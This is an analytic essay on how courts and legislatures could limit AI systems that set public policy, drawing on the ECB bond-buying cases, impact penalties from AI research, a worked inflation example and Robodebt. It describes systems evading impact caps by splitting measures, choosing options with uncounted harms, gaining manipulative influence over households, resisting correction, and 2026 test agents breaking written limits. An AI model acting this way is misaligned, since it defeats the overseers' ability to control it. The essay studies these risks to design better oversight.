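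Turner, who invented attainable utility preservation, says in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the method reduces an agent's impact, but that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to keep its own options open may stop people from correcting it.

Judges have a clear advantage over a general penalty because they can tell harm from mere change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't solve this, since a high weight shuts the plant and a low one leaves the risk of poison. A judge would ask what the waste does to people. The designer could build that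 into the measure, but would then have to state the value of each kind of effect. A general penalty was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

The weight sets how heavily a policy's side effects count against its benefits, which the German judges never specified. Putting the weight in a statute would make it public, but the number would mean little unless the legislature also fixed the auxiliary goals and their units. A weight of 2 is severe if the auxiliary goals run from 0 to 100 and the task is worth 1, but trivial if the goals run from 0 to 1 and the task is worth 100.

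A law can also rank its aims instead of weighting them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) compares two ways of doing this in AI. An earlier method puts the task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can within an allowed loss of performance. The paper's own method limits harm first, then lets the system pursue its objective within that limit. The EU treaties' ban on lending to governments is of the second type, because it holds even if a loan would help to steady prices. Nicolaides proposes that the ECB choose the least disruptive of the measures that achieve price stability, which is a rule of the first type with no allowed loss of performance.

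### When the task is to change things

A government would set up a policy system to change something. Unlike the agent in the room, which could walk round the vase, a central bank cannot avoid affecting employment, so a penalty on changes in employment is partly a penalty on the bank's task.

Suppose a system has to cut a country's emissions by 40 million tonnes and earns a task reward of 6 for every 10 million. The first 10 million come from a few power plants and change the auxiliary goals by 1 on average. Each further 10 million affects more of transport, housing and farming, and the changes are 2, 3 and 4. The penalty for each step is its change multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 1, every penalty is below 6 and the system makes the whole cut. At 2.5, the penalties are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so it stops at 20 million tonnes. At any weight above 6, it does nothing.

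In this example, no penalty weight both spares farming and meets the target. If the law makes the target binding, a system that stops halfway is failing at its job, as the ECB would be if it tolerated low inflation to spare savers. If the weight is low enough to allow the full cut, farming's only protection is the system's preference for the least disruptive route, which is still useful where there are several routes. The SafeLife results show that this preference can have little effect on task performance, but the green cells there were separate from the task, unlike most side effects of monetary policy.

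Better forecasts could make the conflict worse. A system that forecasts in great detail will predict that a bus leaving two minutes later changes who meets whom and everything that follows. Lindner and colleagues expect such a system to do nothing unless the penalty's weight is very small, in which case the penalty may allow serious harm. The EU Court faced a similar problem in *Weiss* and declined to hold the ECB's foresight against the bank. A designer could have the system count average rents by district and ignore individual tenants, or compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on probabilities.

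The penalty could instead compare the system's actions with what a competent human policymaker would do, rather than with inaction. An ordinary rate rise would then incur almost no penalty, while measures that no committee would have taken would be penalized. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from Kosoy (2021), whose reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This comparison would reduce the conflict between limiting side effects and being useful, but it would also reduce the system's advantage over the committee. Somebody would also have to keep a committee practised at making policy to know what it would have done.

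Lindner and colleagues also suggest that a system could ask a person when the penalty is high, which seems the most promising use of penalties in government. The emissions system could close the power plants by itself but take its plans for farming to parliament. People would then decide on the farming plans, so the system would not be acting as an AI policy system there. A court could check whether the system had referred every measure with a penalty above the threshold, provided that someone other than the system calculated the penalty.

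## A worked example with one inflation target, three measures and five tests

Judges could rule differently on the same measure depending on whether they looked at its purpose, its direct effect, its costs, its means or its total impact. Suppose a legislature gives an AI system a central bank's task of keeping inflation at 2 per cent. The system can change interest rates and trade bonds, as a central bank does. Software also connects it to the country's energy reserves, rail fares, public building contracts and a messaging service that reaches most households. It forecasts inflation of 3 per cent next year and finds three measures that would each remove the extra percentage point. All the numbers for these measures are invented.

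Real central banks face forecasts like this. According to The Brussels Times' *ECB raises rates again as Middle East conflict drives inflation pressures* (2026), the ECB's staff projected in September 2026 that inflation would average 3.0 per cent that year, and the bank raised rates by a quarter of a point. The Straits Times' *ECB raises interest rates to fight off inflation jump* (2026) attributes the inflation to higher energy costs from the war in Iran, but the ECB does not sell fuel or run trains.

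### Three measures that each remove one point

Measure A raises interest rates, so households and firms spend less. Some people lose their jobs, the government pays more interest on its debt, and house prices fall.

Measure B holds down particular prices. The system sells fuel from the energy reserves, freezes rail fares for a year and delays public building contracts, so that builders compete for less work. The government has to make up the railways' lost revenue, compensate the contractors and refill the reserves later.

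Measure C sends 20 million households tailored advice to postpone purchases. A family with a nine-year-old car might learn that they can safely wait until next autumn to replace it, and a couple planning a new kitchen might get a forecast of what builders will charge in a year. If enough households wait, shops and builders have fewer customers and hold their prices down.

| Effect, compared with doing nothing | A: interest rates | B: reserves, fares and contracts | C: tailored advice |
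|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | −1 point | −1 point | −1 point |
| Unemployment | +0.6 points | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Cost to the government budget | €4 billion | €9 billion | €0.1 billion |
| House prices | −4% | 0% | −1% |

The mandate covers only inflation and leaves employment, the budget and housing to other public bodies, so everything below the first row is a side effect.

### Purpose and direct effect

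All three measures pass the purpose test, which the Court of Justice of the European Union applied to the ECB's bond purchases. The system chose each measure to bring inflation back to 2 per cent, and under that court's reasoning it does not matter that the system foresaw the lost jobs. This assumes the reviewing court has good evidence of the system's aim.

Measure B shows that such a pass may mean little. In its November 2025 Budget, the British government took levies off energy bills and froze many English rail fares. Its *Budget 2025 fact sheet* (2025) mentions the fare freeze twice, once as a way to put money in people's pockets and once as a way to bring down inflation. Both descriptions are accurate. The purpose test would therefore allow a transport minister to freeze fares to help commuters, and an AI policy system to freeze the same fares to steady prices.

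The direct-effect test, which courts have used in disputes over electricity and housing, distinguishes slightly between the measures. Measure A passes because a rate rise acts first on the cost of borrowing, which is where monetary policy usually starts.

Measure B is doubtful. It affects prices more directly than A, since a fare freeze lowers measured inflation as soon as the usual increase would have taken effect, while a rate rise can take a year or more. But B acts just as directly on the government's budget. The British measures worked partly by moving a cost from bills to taxes. HM Treasury's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025) lists a plan for the government to pay 75 per cent of the domestic share of the Renewables Obligation, a scheme whose cost had been part of household energy bills. A judge could see this as a measure against inflation or a change in public spending, depending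 on whether they started from the bills or the taxes.

Measure C is arguable. A rate rise lowers inflation by reducing first what people borrow and then what they spend, and C starts at the second step. Its defenders could say that it acts directly on a recognised step in monetary policy and skips the steps that put people out of work. A claimant could answer that monetary policy works through money and credit, and that telling families when to buy a car is consumer policy, which may not be any public body's business. The causal chain is short on either view, so counting its steps would not settle the dispute.

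### What the side effects cost

Under the weighing test, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2020) required the aim of a bond-buying programme and its economic effects to be "identified, weighed and balanced against one another". The table identifies the effects but gives them in three units, so somebody has to decide how many euros a lost job or a cheaper house is worth.

Suppose the judge counts each 0.1 point of unemployment as €1 billion and each 1 per cent fall in house prices as €1 billion. Measure A then costs 6 + 4 + 4 = €14 billion, B costs 1 + 9 + 0 = €10 billion, and C costs 2 + 0.1 + 1 = €3.1 billion. On this count the rate rise, the standard response to inflation, is the most harmful of the three.

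Another judge might use lower values, €0.5 billion for each 0.1 point of unemployment and €0.25 billion for each 1 per cent off house prices. A now costs 3 + 4 + 1 = €8 billion, B costs 0.5 + 9 + 0 = €9.5 billion, and C costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = €1.35 billion. The order of A and B is reversed, although the forecasts are the same.

A little algebra shows where the order changes. If v is the value in billions of euros of each 0.1 point of unemployment, and w is the value of each 1 per cent off house prices, then:

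cost of A = 6v + 4 + 4w

cost of B = v + 9

Measure A does more total damage than B whenever 5v + 4w is greater than 5. The higher values of v and w give 9 and the lower ones give 3.5, so the choice between them decides which measure is worse, and neither pair is absurd. Measure C is less sensitive to this choice. It does less damage than A on all three counts, so its total is lower at any positive values, and its total is also lower than B's unless v + w is greater than 8.9.

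A fall in house prices is not obviously a cost. Owners lose, but people who want to buy a first home gain, and the German judges had complained about bond purchases that pushed house prices up. If the first judge counted each 1 per cent fall as a gain of €1 billion, A would cost 6 + 4 − 4 = €6 billion, which is less than B's unchanged €10 billion, even with the higher value for unemployment.

So far this only ranks the measures. To hold that one of them exceeds the mandate, the judge also has to value the benefit, which here is one point less inflation. If that is worth €12 billion, A is disproportionate at the higher values and proportionate at the lower ones, while B and C are proportionate at both. Courts that use different values could therefore disagree about whether an ordinary rate rise is ultra vires.

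The forecasts also matter, especially the budget forecast. With the lower values, A is cheaper than B only if its budget cost is below €5.5 billion. Governments with large debts can lose far more than that when rates rise. The *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) of the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent budget forecaster, estimates that a one-point increase in the Bank of England's rate and in government bond yields would worsen the budget by £16 billion in 2029–30. That figure is for one country in one year, and a rate rise may not move all bond yields by as much, but it suggests that a claimant could plausibly dispute the system's €4 billion forecast.

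The assumption that each measure removes one point is also generous to B. The Office for Budget Responsibility expected British policy measures, mainly the cut in energy bills and a longer freeze on fuel duty, to lower inflation by 0.3 points in 2026, with a peak of 0.5 points in the second quarter. In AJ Bell's *UK budget to help bring down inflation from spring, say BoE officials*, the Bank of England's deputy governor estimates that the measures on household bills will lower inflation by 0.4 to 0.5 points from that quarter. The two estimates are fairly close, which is encouraging for a court that needs an outside check, but both are much less than a full point.

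The effects of such measures may also wear off. In *Budget Shouldn't Prompt BOE Cuts*, Moore quotes David Miles of the budget office calling the effect on inflation "to a significant extent, temporary". If the imaginary system had to repeat B in a second year while A's effect lasted for both, B would cost €20 billion at the higher values and A would still cost €14 billion, so their order would change again.

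### The list of instruments and the cap

The permitted-means test needs none of these values. Suppose the statute lists only interest rates and the purchase and sale of financial assets, roughly what a central bank may use. Measure A passes, but B and C fail because the system has no legal power over fuel, fares, building contracts or household advice, even though its software can reach all of them. The lower costs of B and C do not change this result, because a milder measure can still be of a different kind from the ones the law lists, as the U.S. Supreme Court held about tariffs.

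A legislature could also set a cap on total impact, which is stricter than the impact penalties that AI researchers have proposed because it forbids any measure above a fixed total. To add up effects in different units, the designer divides each one by an amount that seems large for its kind. Here the amounts are 0.5 points of unemployment, €10 billion and 5 per cent of house prices:

impact of A = 0.6/0.5 + 4/10 + 4/5 = 2.4

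impact of B = 0.1/0.5 + 9/10 + 0/5 = 1.1

impact of C = 0.2/0.5 + 0.1/10 + 1/5 = 0.61

With a cap of 1, only C is lawful.

The three amounts imply a euro value for a lost job, although the cap looks more neutral than weighing because it doesn't state one. If 0.5 points of unemployment count for as much as €10 billion, each 0.1 point counts as €2 billion, and by the same reasoning so does each 1 per cent off house prices. At those values the measures cost €24 billion, €11 billion and €6.1 billion, which is ten times their impact scores. The cap is therefore a weighing test with a limit that stays at €10 billion whether a measure removes one point of inflation or five.

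The choice of amounts can also reverse the order of A and B. If the designer divided by 1 point, €5 billion and 10 per cent instead, A would score 1.8 and B 1.9. A legislature that wrote a cap into law would have to set these amounts too, or whoever configured the system would decide which measures were lawful.

| Test | A: interest rates | B: reserves, fares and contracts | C: tailored advice |
|---|---|---|---|
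| Purpose | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Direct effect | Passes | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Weighing, higher values | €14 billion | €10 billion | €3.1 billion |
| Weighing, lower values | €8 billion | €9.5 billion | €1.35 billion |
| Permitted means | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Impact cap of 1 | Fails (2.4) | Fails (1.1) | Passes (0.61) |

### When two sensible limits forbid everything

A cautious legislature might want both a list of instruments and a cap. In this example the list allows only A and the cap allows only C, so together they forbid all three measures and inflation stays at 3 per cent. Each limit looks reasonable alone, and the drafters might not notice the conflict until the system reported that no measure was allowed.

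Raising the cap to 2.5 makes A lawful again, but the cap then no longer excludes B or C, so only the list can exclude them. No cap could allow A while excluding the other two, because A has the highest score. A cap between 0.61 and 1.1 allows only C, one between 1.1 and 2.4 allows B and C, and a higher one allows all three.

The system could also use a smaller version of measure A. If the side effects shrink in proportion, a rate rise with an impact of exactly 1 would remove about 0.4 points and leave inflation near 2.6 per cent. The legislature may want that result, but if so, it should state in the statute that missing the target is acceptable.

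The system could also get around a badly drafted cap by raising rates in three steps, each with an impact of 0.8 and each removing a third of a point. Every step would be under the cap of 1, but the total impact would be 2.4. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to the combined impact of everything the system does in a year.

The order in which a court applies the limits also matters. Suppose the statute combines the list with Nicolaides's rule of choosing the least disruptive measure that achieves price stability. If the judge first removes everything outside the list and then looks for the least disruptive measure, the result is A. If the judge looks for the least disruptive measure first, the result is C, which the judge must then reject because it is not on the list. The first order seems better because it leaves the system a lawful way to do its job, but a statute that simply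 contained both rules would not settle which order to use.

### Effects missing from the total

By these calculations, measure C is the least harmful, though it is the furthest from ordinary central banking. It may really be better, since it adds only a third as much to unemployment as a rate rise does, and waiting for a new car seems a small thing to ask of people in return. A legislature that agreed could add household advice to the list.

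But the three side effects in the table are the familiar ones of interest rates, so they describe measure A quite well and the other measures less well. Measure B, for example, leaves the country with less fuel. In September 2026, euro-area gas storage was below historic norms as winter approached, according to The Straits Times. A system that sold reserves at such a time would add to the risk of a shortage. The three numbers would not show that risk, or crowded trains, or a school that opens a year late.

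For C, the main omission is influence over households. To write useful advice, the system would need to know what 20 million families earn, own and plan to buy, and it would learn which wording makes each of them wait. It could later use this influence for other purposes, and families could not easily tell whether the advice served them or the inflation target. Someone who postponed a roof repair on the system's advice might end up with a leak.

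Suppose the designer adds the number of households that receive tailored advice, divided by 10 million, to the impact score. C's score rises from 0.61 to 2.61, the worst of the three and above even the cap of 2.5. Dividing by 100 million instead would raise it only to 0.81, which is under the cap of 1. C stays within that cap only if the divisor is more than about 51 million, and there is no economic basis for choosing the divisor.

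A defender of C could object that interest rates also influence households, and that a family can't ignore a larger mortgage payment the way it can ignore a message. If the designer counted every household whose spending changes, A might score as badly as C. But everyone can see the same interest rate and argue about it in public, while each family sees only its own advice. Whether that makes C worse is a political judgement, and adding a fourth number to the formula would only hide that judgement.

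This problem grows with the number of measures a system can consider. A system that ranks ten thousand options by their counted side effects will tend to pick ones whose side effects are mostly uncounted, because those options score best, even if the system is not trying to evade the law. The permitted-means test is less vulnerable to this problem because a judge can reject C on the ground that the statute does not mention household advice, without first finding out how the advice affects the people who receive it.

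## What else restrained central banks, and whether it would restrain an AI

The ECB faced other checks besides the courts. Anyone could look up the inflation rate, governments could offset some of the harm its measures caused, and its bond purchases went on for years, which gave people time to sue. A judge takes less of a risk in allowing a public body's actions to have wide side effects if others can limit the damage.

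There is some evidence that judges tolerate more from an institution when something else restrains it. In the American electricity case, the majority was more confident about the regulator's rule because each state could keep its own consumers out of the scheme. In 2020, the German Constitutional Court wanted stricter review of the ECB partly because governments and voters cannot instruct it. The EU Court argued mainly from purpose and necessity, so it is only an inference that other restraints made its tolerance safe. If the inference is right, a court that applied *Weiss* to an AI policy system would copy only part of what kept the ECB in check.

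### An objective that outsiders can monitor

Whoever can create money can in effect levy a tax, because a burst of inflation reduces the value of savings. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that elected ministers should not hold this power, since they could use it to get around parliament's control of taxes. He would give it to an unelected body, but only on certain conditions.

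The legislature should set an objective that others can monitor, such as 2 per cent inflation. A mandate for "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term" lets the bank decide what counts as success. The legislature should also be able to change or withdraw the mandate, and should itself make any major decisions about who gains and who loses. The bank should keep its operations as small and simple as its task allows, and explain in advance what it could lawfully do in a crisis.

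Legislators must also understand what they have delegated. Tucker expects that they could explain why low and stable inflation is good, but doubts that they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, which economists can only estimate and most formulas for setting rates depend on.

An AI with a 2 per cent inflation target could meet the monitoring condition about as well as a central bank does, because a statistics office would publish the inflation rate whoever set policy. The check would be weaker if the AI could freeze rail fares or other prices that the statisticians record. Even a reliable figure would show only whether the AI had met its target, not whether it had used lawful means to do so.

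Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, a chapter from the University of Amsterdam, objects that real mandates give central banks "only the most generic guidance". Before a mandate can lead to a bond purchase, somebody has to turn its aim into a number, choose a strategy, set the interest rate or the volume of purchases, and decide which assets to trade. The central bank usually makes all four decisions. The U.S. Federal Reserve, whose law does not rank its aims, chose its own inflation target. Among the major central banks, only the Bank of England receives its target from the treasury.

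These decisions also affect how wealth is distributed. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's asset purchases increased the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by an average of £3,000 each and that of the richest tenth by an average of £350,000 each. Under Tucker's conditions, a legislature would have decided whether to accept such a difference.

The objection accurately describes how central banks work, but it does not refute Tucker's account of how legislatures ought to delegate. Van 't Klooster accepts that some discretion is unavoidable and thinks legislatures should decide how much to allow. But if central banks had this much discretion, their written objectives cannot have restrained them very tightly.

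Part of the restraint may have come from the people in charge. Tucker thinks central bankers stick to their task if they want the public and their colleagues to respect them for doing it. Van 't Klooster adds that they know their legitimacy is fragile and often follow public opinion. For example, the Federal Reserve stayed out of an international network of central banks on climate change during Donald Trump's first presidency, but announced soon after Joe Biden won the 2020 election that it would join.

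An AI system has no career to protect and no colleagues whose respect it could lose. Its developers could train it to keep to its mandate, which might also restrain it, but the AI agents that researchers tested in 2026 often broke written limits that blocked their tasks. The officials who operate the system would still have reputations to protect, but they might be slow to switch it off if they had been taking credit for its results.

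A legislature could compensate by making more of the four decisions itself. It could set the inflation figure and list the assets the system may trade, so that the system decides only how much to trade and when. Before the euro, German law similarly specified which assets the Bundesbank could trade.

Governments also influence central banks by choosing their leaders, but a dispute about who may hold office is different from scope review. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*, which arose from the president's attempts to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission and a governor of the Federal Reserve. Neither case was about whether an interest-rate decision lay within the Federal Reserve's mandate. Similarly, a power to replace an AI model would not settle whether the old model's measures had been lawful.

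### Governments that can offset the effects

When an ECB rate rise puts builders out of work, their national government can pay them benefits, retrain them or order new public housing. The ECB cannot stop it, because member states control their own taxes and public spending. Elected politicians therefore still have a say in who loses from monetary policy.

Governments have less influence over the total cost. If a rate rise adds €1,000 a year to a family's mortgage payments and the government gives the family €1,000 back, the family has no reason to spend less. If the government did this for everyone, inflation would stay high and the ECB would probably raise rates again. The government can more easily protect the poorest borrowers and leave the others to cut back. Even this costs money, when the government's own debt has become more expensive.

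This restraint would survive if an AI policy system had only a central bank's instruments. It would weaken if the system also controlled fuel reserves, rail fares and public building contracts, because the government would then have fewer ways to respond. A legislature that wants to keep the restraint therefore has a reason to grant the system few instruments, even if more of them would let it reach its target at lower cost.

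Speed matters too. If a parliament cut taxes for renters in April, an AI that adjusted its policy every day could cancel the effect on their spending by May. Parliaments usually pass one main budget a year, so this one might have to wait until the next budget to respond. A central bank can also counteract a tax cut, but its committee meets only every few weeks and explains its decisions in public, so a finance minister has more chance to see the response coming.

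### A mandate that the legislature can change

Tucker notes that the ECB is an exception to his condition that a legislature can change the mandate. Its mandate is in the EU treaties, which the member states can amend only together, so no single parliament can narrow it. The EU Court still allowed the ECB's actions to have wide side effects. This suggests that courts can be lenient even when one of these restraints is missing, though its absence may help explain why the German judges were less willing to be.

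An AI policy system would probably have its mandate in an ordinary statute, which a parliamentary majority could amend to narrow or widen the mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how legislators might widen it for a system much more capable than the people overseeing it. They see the system do well and vote to give it another task. In a crisis it acts beyond its powers, and they approve this afterwards because it worked. Since many problems span several policy fields, there is usually a case for extending its powers a little further.

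Scope review cannot prevent the first kind of expansion, because an act under a validly widened mandate is lawful. An expiry date would help, since the legislature would then have to vote to keep the system. But after ten years the ministry might have nobody left who could do the work, and a vote to end the mandate would then be hard to win.

### How long the bond-buying case took

Central banks also act slowly enough for courts to examine a programme while it is still running. Even so, the ECB's large bond-buying programme (the PSPP) ran for more than five years before a court found fault with it.

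| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | The ECB adopts the PSPP |
| October 2017 | The German Constitutional Court rejects requests to suspend German participation |
| December 2018 | The EU Court upholds the programme in *Weiss* |
| October 2019 | The German court refuses a suspension again |
| May 2020 | The German court holds that the ECB acted ultra vires |
| July 2020 | The German parliament declares itself satisfied with the ECB's explanation |
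| April 2021 | The German court refuses to order further enforcement |

The German court had no direct power over the ECB, so it relied on the Bundesbank, which carries out part of the bond purchases. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021), the judgment required the Bundesbank, after at most three months, to stop buying bonds under the programme and prepare to sell those it held, unless the ECB had shown in a new decision that the side effects were not out of proportion to the programme's aim.

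The ECB's Governing Council discussed those side effects on 3 and 4 June 2020. *Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Anleihekaufprogramm PSPP der Europäischen Zentralbank* (2020), a motion the German parliament later adopted, summarises the discussion. The Council acknowledged that bond purchases could hurt savers, encourage risky investments and keep unprofitable firms alive. But it said that interest rate cuts carried the same risks, and that the purchases also raised wages and employment. Its members weighed the benefits and side effects differently, but agreed that the benefits had clearly been greater so far.

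At the same meeting, the Council decided to keep buying €20 billion of assets a month under the wider programme that includes the PSPP, on top of a temporary €120 billion for that year. On 26 June Germany's finance ministry received eight confidential ECB documents and told parliament the same day that they met the court's requirements. The government later said it had spent weeks on the review beforehand, and the court found this plausible. According to OMFIF's *ECB steps up proportionality commitment* (2020), the material ran to 300 pages.

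From the weekend of 27 June, members of parliament could read the documents. On 2 July, a large majority voted to accept the ECB's explanation. Four members who dissented complained, among other things, that the documents were in English and partly secret. Earlier on the day of the vote, Yves Mersch of the ECB's Executive Board had said that he saw "no obstacle" to further Bundesbank purchases, BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported.

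The claimants asked to see the documents too. When the government and parliament did not provide them, the claimants went back to court, which rejected their applications in April 2021. The judges held that they could not use an enforcement order to review measures taken after the original judgment, so the claimants would need to bring a new case. They added that the government and parliament had wide discretion and had done much more than nothing. They did not decide whether the ECB's weighing of side effects met the legal standard.

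The judgment had no visible effect on the purchases. In one week in May 2021, a year after the judgment, the ECB bought a net €4.3 billion of assets under the PSPP, according to FXStreet's *ECB bought net €24.16 billion of assets last week* (2021). Net purchases under the wider programme ended in July 2022, according to CPRAM's *Markets and strategies*. The Governing Council had already said in June 2020 that it expected to end them shortly before it raised interest rates, so monetary policy explains the end of the purchases better than the court does.

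The ECB did change how it explained itself. OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks, counted four uses of "proportionality" or "proportionate" in the published accounts of 42 meetings since 2015, and nine in the three most recent accounts. This is weak evidence that the Council's decisions changed. The ECB had already announced a review of its instruments and their side effects in January 2020, before the judgment, so the judgment does not fully explain its later attention to those effects.

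The Bundesbank's role may be the most useful part of this history for an AI policy system, because the court could order a separate institution, staffed by people, to stop. If an AI system sent its instructions straight to payment software that it also controlled, a judge would have no comparable institution to order. A legislature could require a separate body to carry out the system's larger measures and to stop if a court ordered it to.

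### An automated scheme without legal authority

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that judges can tell when an automated system has clearly exceeded its legal power. Under Australian law, welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. From 2015 the government divided annual income figures from the tax office by 26 and treated the result as what people had earned every fortnight. By 2016 most of the process was automated.

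This calculation was wrong for anyone with an irregular income. If a student earned A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the next six, the software would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight of the year. The government would then demand some of the benefits back, and she would have to prove she did not owe the money.

No law allowed the government to establish a debt from such an average alone. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that the averages did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government dropped it, which left little for the judges to decide.

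A second claimant, Deanna Amato, succeeded. The government stopped relying on averages alone on 19 November 2019, and eight days later it conceded in court that her debt was invalid. So the government itself stopped the scheme, under pressure from a case it expected to lose.

By then the scheme had affected hundreds of thousands of people. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in the settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

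Robodebt was not an AI policy system, because people chose the rule that the software applied. The legal issue was also much easier than the one in *Weiss*, because a judge only had to compare the calculation with the statute, without weighing side effects or looking for the software's purpose.

The main difficulty was getting a ruling at all. The average debt was about A$4,000, a lot of money to someone on benefits but less than a court case would usually cost. The government could also end a case by giving up that one debt and keep collecting the others. The operator of an AI policy system could do the same by exempting each person who sued. A legislature could prevent this by letting judges rule on the whole scheme even after the claimant has been paid, and by giving a public office the money and the right to sue.

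### Procedural safeguards and the capability gap

Courts already oversee agencies whose work they only partly understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that American administrative law shows how people could do the same with AI. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency reached the right result can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. The agency must also let the public comment before it makes a rule.

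Caputo applies these lessons to the governance of AI itself and calls the analysis preliminary. In one example, an AI works out when a company should test a new model for dangerous abilities. People give it clear instructions, and an accountable person may still have to accept or reject its proposal. That seems sensible, but the example leaves out the hardest case, in which nobody approves each measure.

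The safeguards could still help in that case. If a bus system had to publish a planned route and wait 60 days for comments, the owners of workshops along the route could point out effects that the system had missed, and the planning department could object. The wait would slow the system somewhat. The system would also have to give its true reasons, and Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI models could eventually check whether it had done so better than anyone can check a human agency. Current tools cannot do this reliably.

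In a more pessimistic paper from April 2026, Rost argues that oversight depends on overseers being roughly as capable as those they oversee. Central banks can be opaque and still be accountable, because legislators have staff economists who can question the bank's leaders, and governments can eventually replace those leaders. One check can make up for the weakness of another. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, these checks would fail together, because overseers who could not judge its performance would not know whether to believe its explanations or when to replace it.

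The argument concerns a hypothetical system that outperforms every human institution across most of government. Rost presents it as political theory, not a forecast, and does not measure how far the system must outperform those institutions before oversight fails. Some checks need little understanding. Voters can see that inflation is 6 per cent, and payment software can block any sum above a fixed limit. Rost would reply that a very capable system could influence the figures people use to judge its results. That is plausible for inflation but harder with a fixed payment limit.

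Rost thinks that better institutions might solve the problem of scope, and suggests "justiciable mandate boundaries enforced by independent review". But the paper also says that judicial review depends on courts being able to assess whether a body has exceeded its authority, and that a superintelligent system would undermine this ability. The two claims are compatible only if judges can apply the boundaries without following the system's reasoning. They might be able to do that with a list of permitted instruments, but not with a rule against disproportionate side effects.

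Caputo and Rost disagree mainly about whether procedure can replace understanding. In 2020 the German judges could tell from the file that a discussion of side effects was missing. They would have needed much more expertise to show that a discussion was wrong, and in 2021 they did not try. An AI system would rarely leave a required topic out of its reasons, so most of its faults would be errors in the discussion, which judges find hardest to detect. This supports Rost. Public comments would help only if some commenters could detect those errors.

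### Remedies once a measure has taken effect

A court's remedies against an ultra vires measure include suspending it during the case, annulling it, and requiring the body that adopted it to give better reasons. Each would work less well against an AI policy system that acted quickly.

Annulment works best when somebody can reverse the measure. A transport authority can refund an unlawful fare rise to passengers who have kept their tickets, but it cannot restore workshops that developers have demolished to build flats beside a new bus line. By the time a court rules, people may be living in the flats, and restoring the old timetable would harm them without helping the workshop owners.

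Even bond purchases take a long time to unwind. The ECB's *Asset purchase programmes* shows that the PSPP still held about €1,724 billion of bonds in May 2026, almost three years after the central banks stopped replacing those that matured. Holdings fell by about €18 billion that month, and at that rate the rest would take eight years to run down. Selling the bonds to speed this up would raise governments' borrowing costs, so a court that ordered it would cause new side effects.

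Decisions made after the challenged measure make the problem worse. If a system changes ten thousand departure times a month and a case takes as long as the German one, the system will make about 620,000 changes before the judgment. Many of them will depend on the measure the court annuls. Somebody would then have to work out a new timetable, and the system under review might be the only body able to do it.

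In its 2021 order, the German court ruled that it could not review later measures without a new case. Under that rule, an AI policy system could replace an annulled measure with a slightly different one the same day, and the claimants would have to start again. A statute could let the original court review any replacement that has much the same effect. The judges would then have to compare two measures, which is easier than adding up all the side effects of one.

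A duty to give reasons may improve later decisions, but it does least for people a measure has already harmed, because it does not reverse their losses. The ECB supplied its reasons within two months and continued to buy bonds. Compensation helps more when the loss is a sum of money and the victims are known, as in Robodebt. It would be much harder to compensate all the tenants across a city whose rents had risen slightly because of a new bus line.

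Suspension is therefore the most valuable of these remedies, though courts are reluctant to use it. Suspending a lawful programme in a crisis may do great harm, and the German court refused to stop German participation in the PSPP while the case was pending. The risk would be smaller if the statute specified what happens during a suspension. For example, it could keep the last interest rate in force or give the decision to a committee of people who had practised making it.

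A legislature could also make delay automatic for measures that are hard to reverse. The system would publish how each measure could be undone, how long that would take and what it would cost. A fare rise with easy refunds could start at once, while a bus route that would lead to demolition would wait until the planning department and the courts have had time to act. An independent office would have to check these claims, because the system could otherwise avoid every delay by calling its measures easy to undo.
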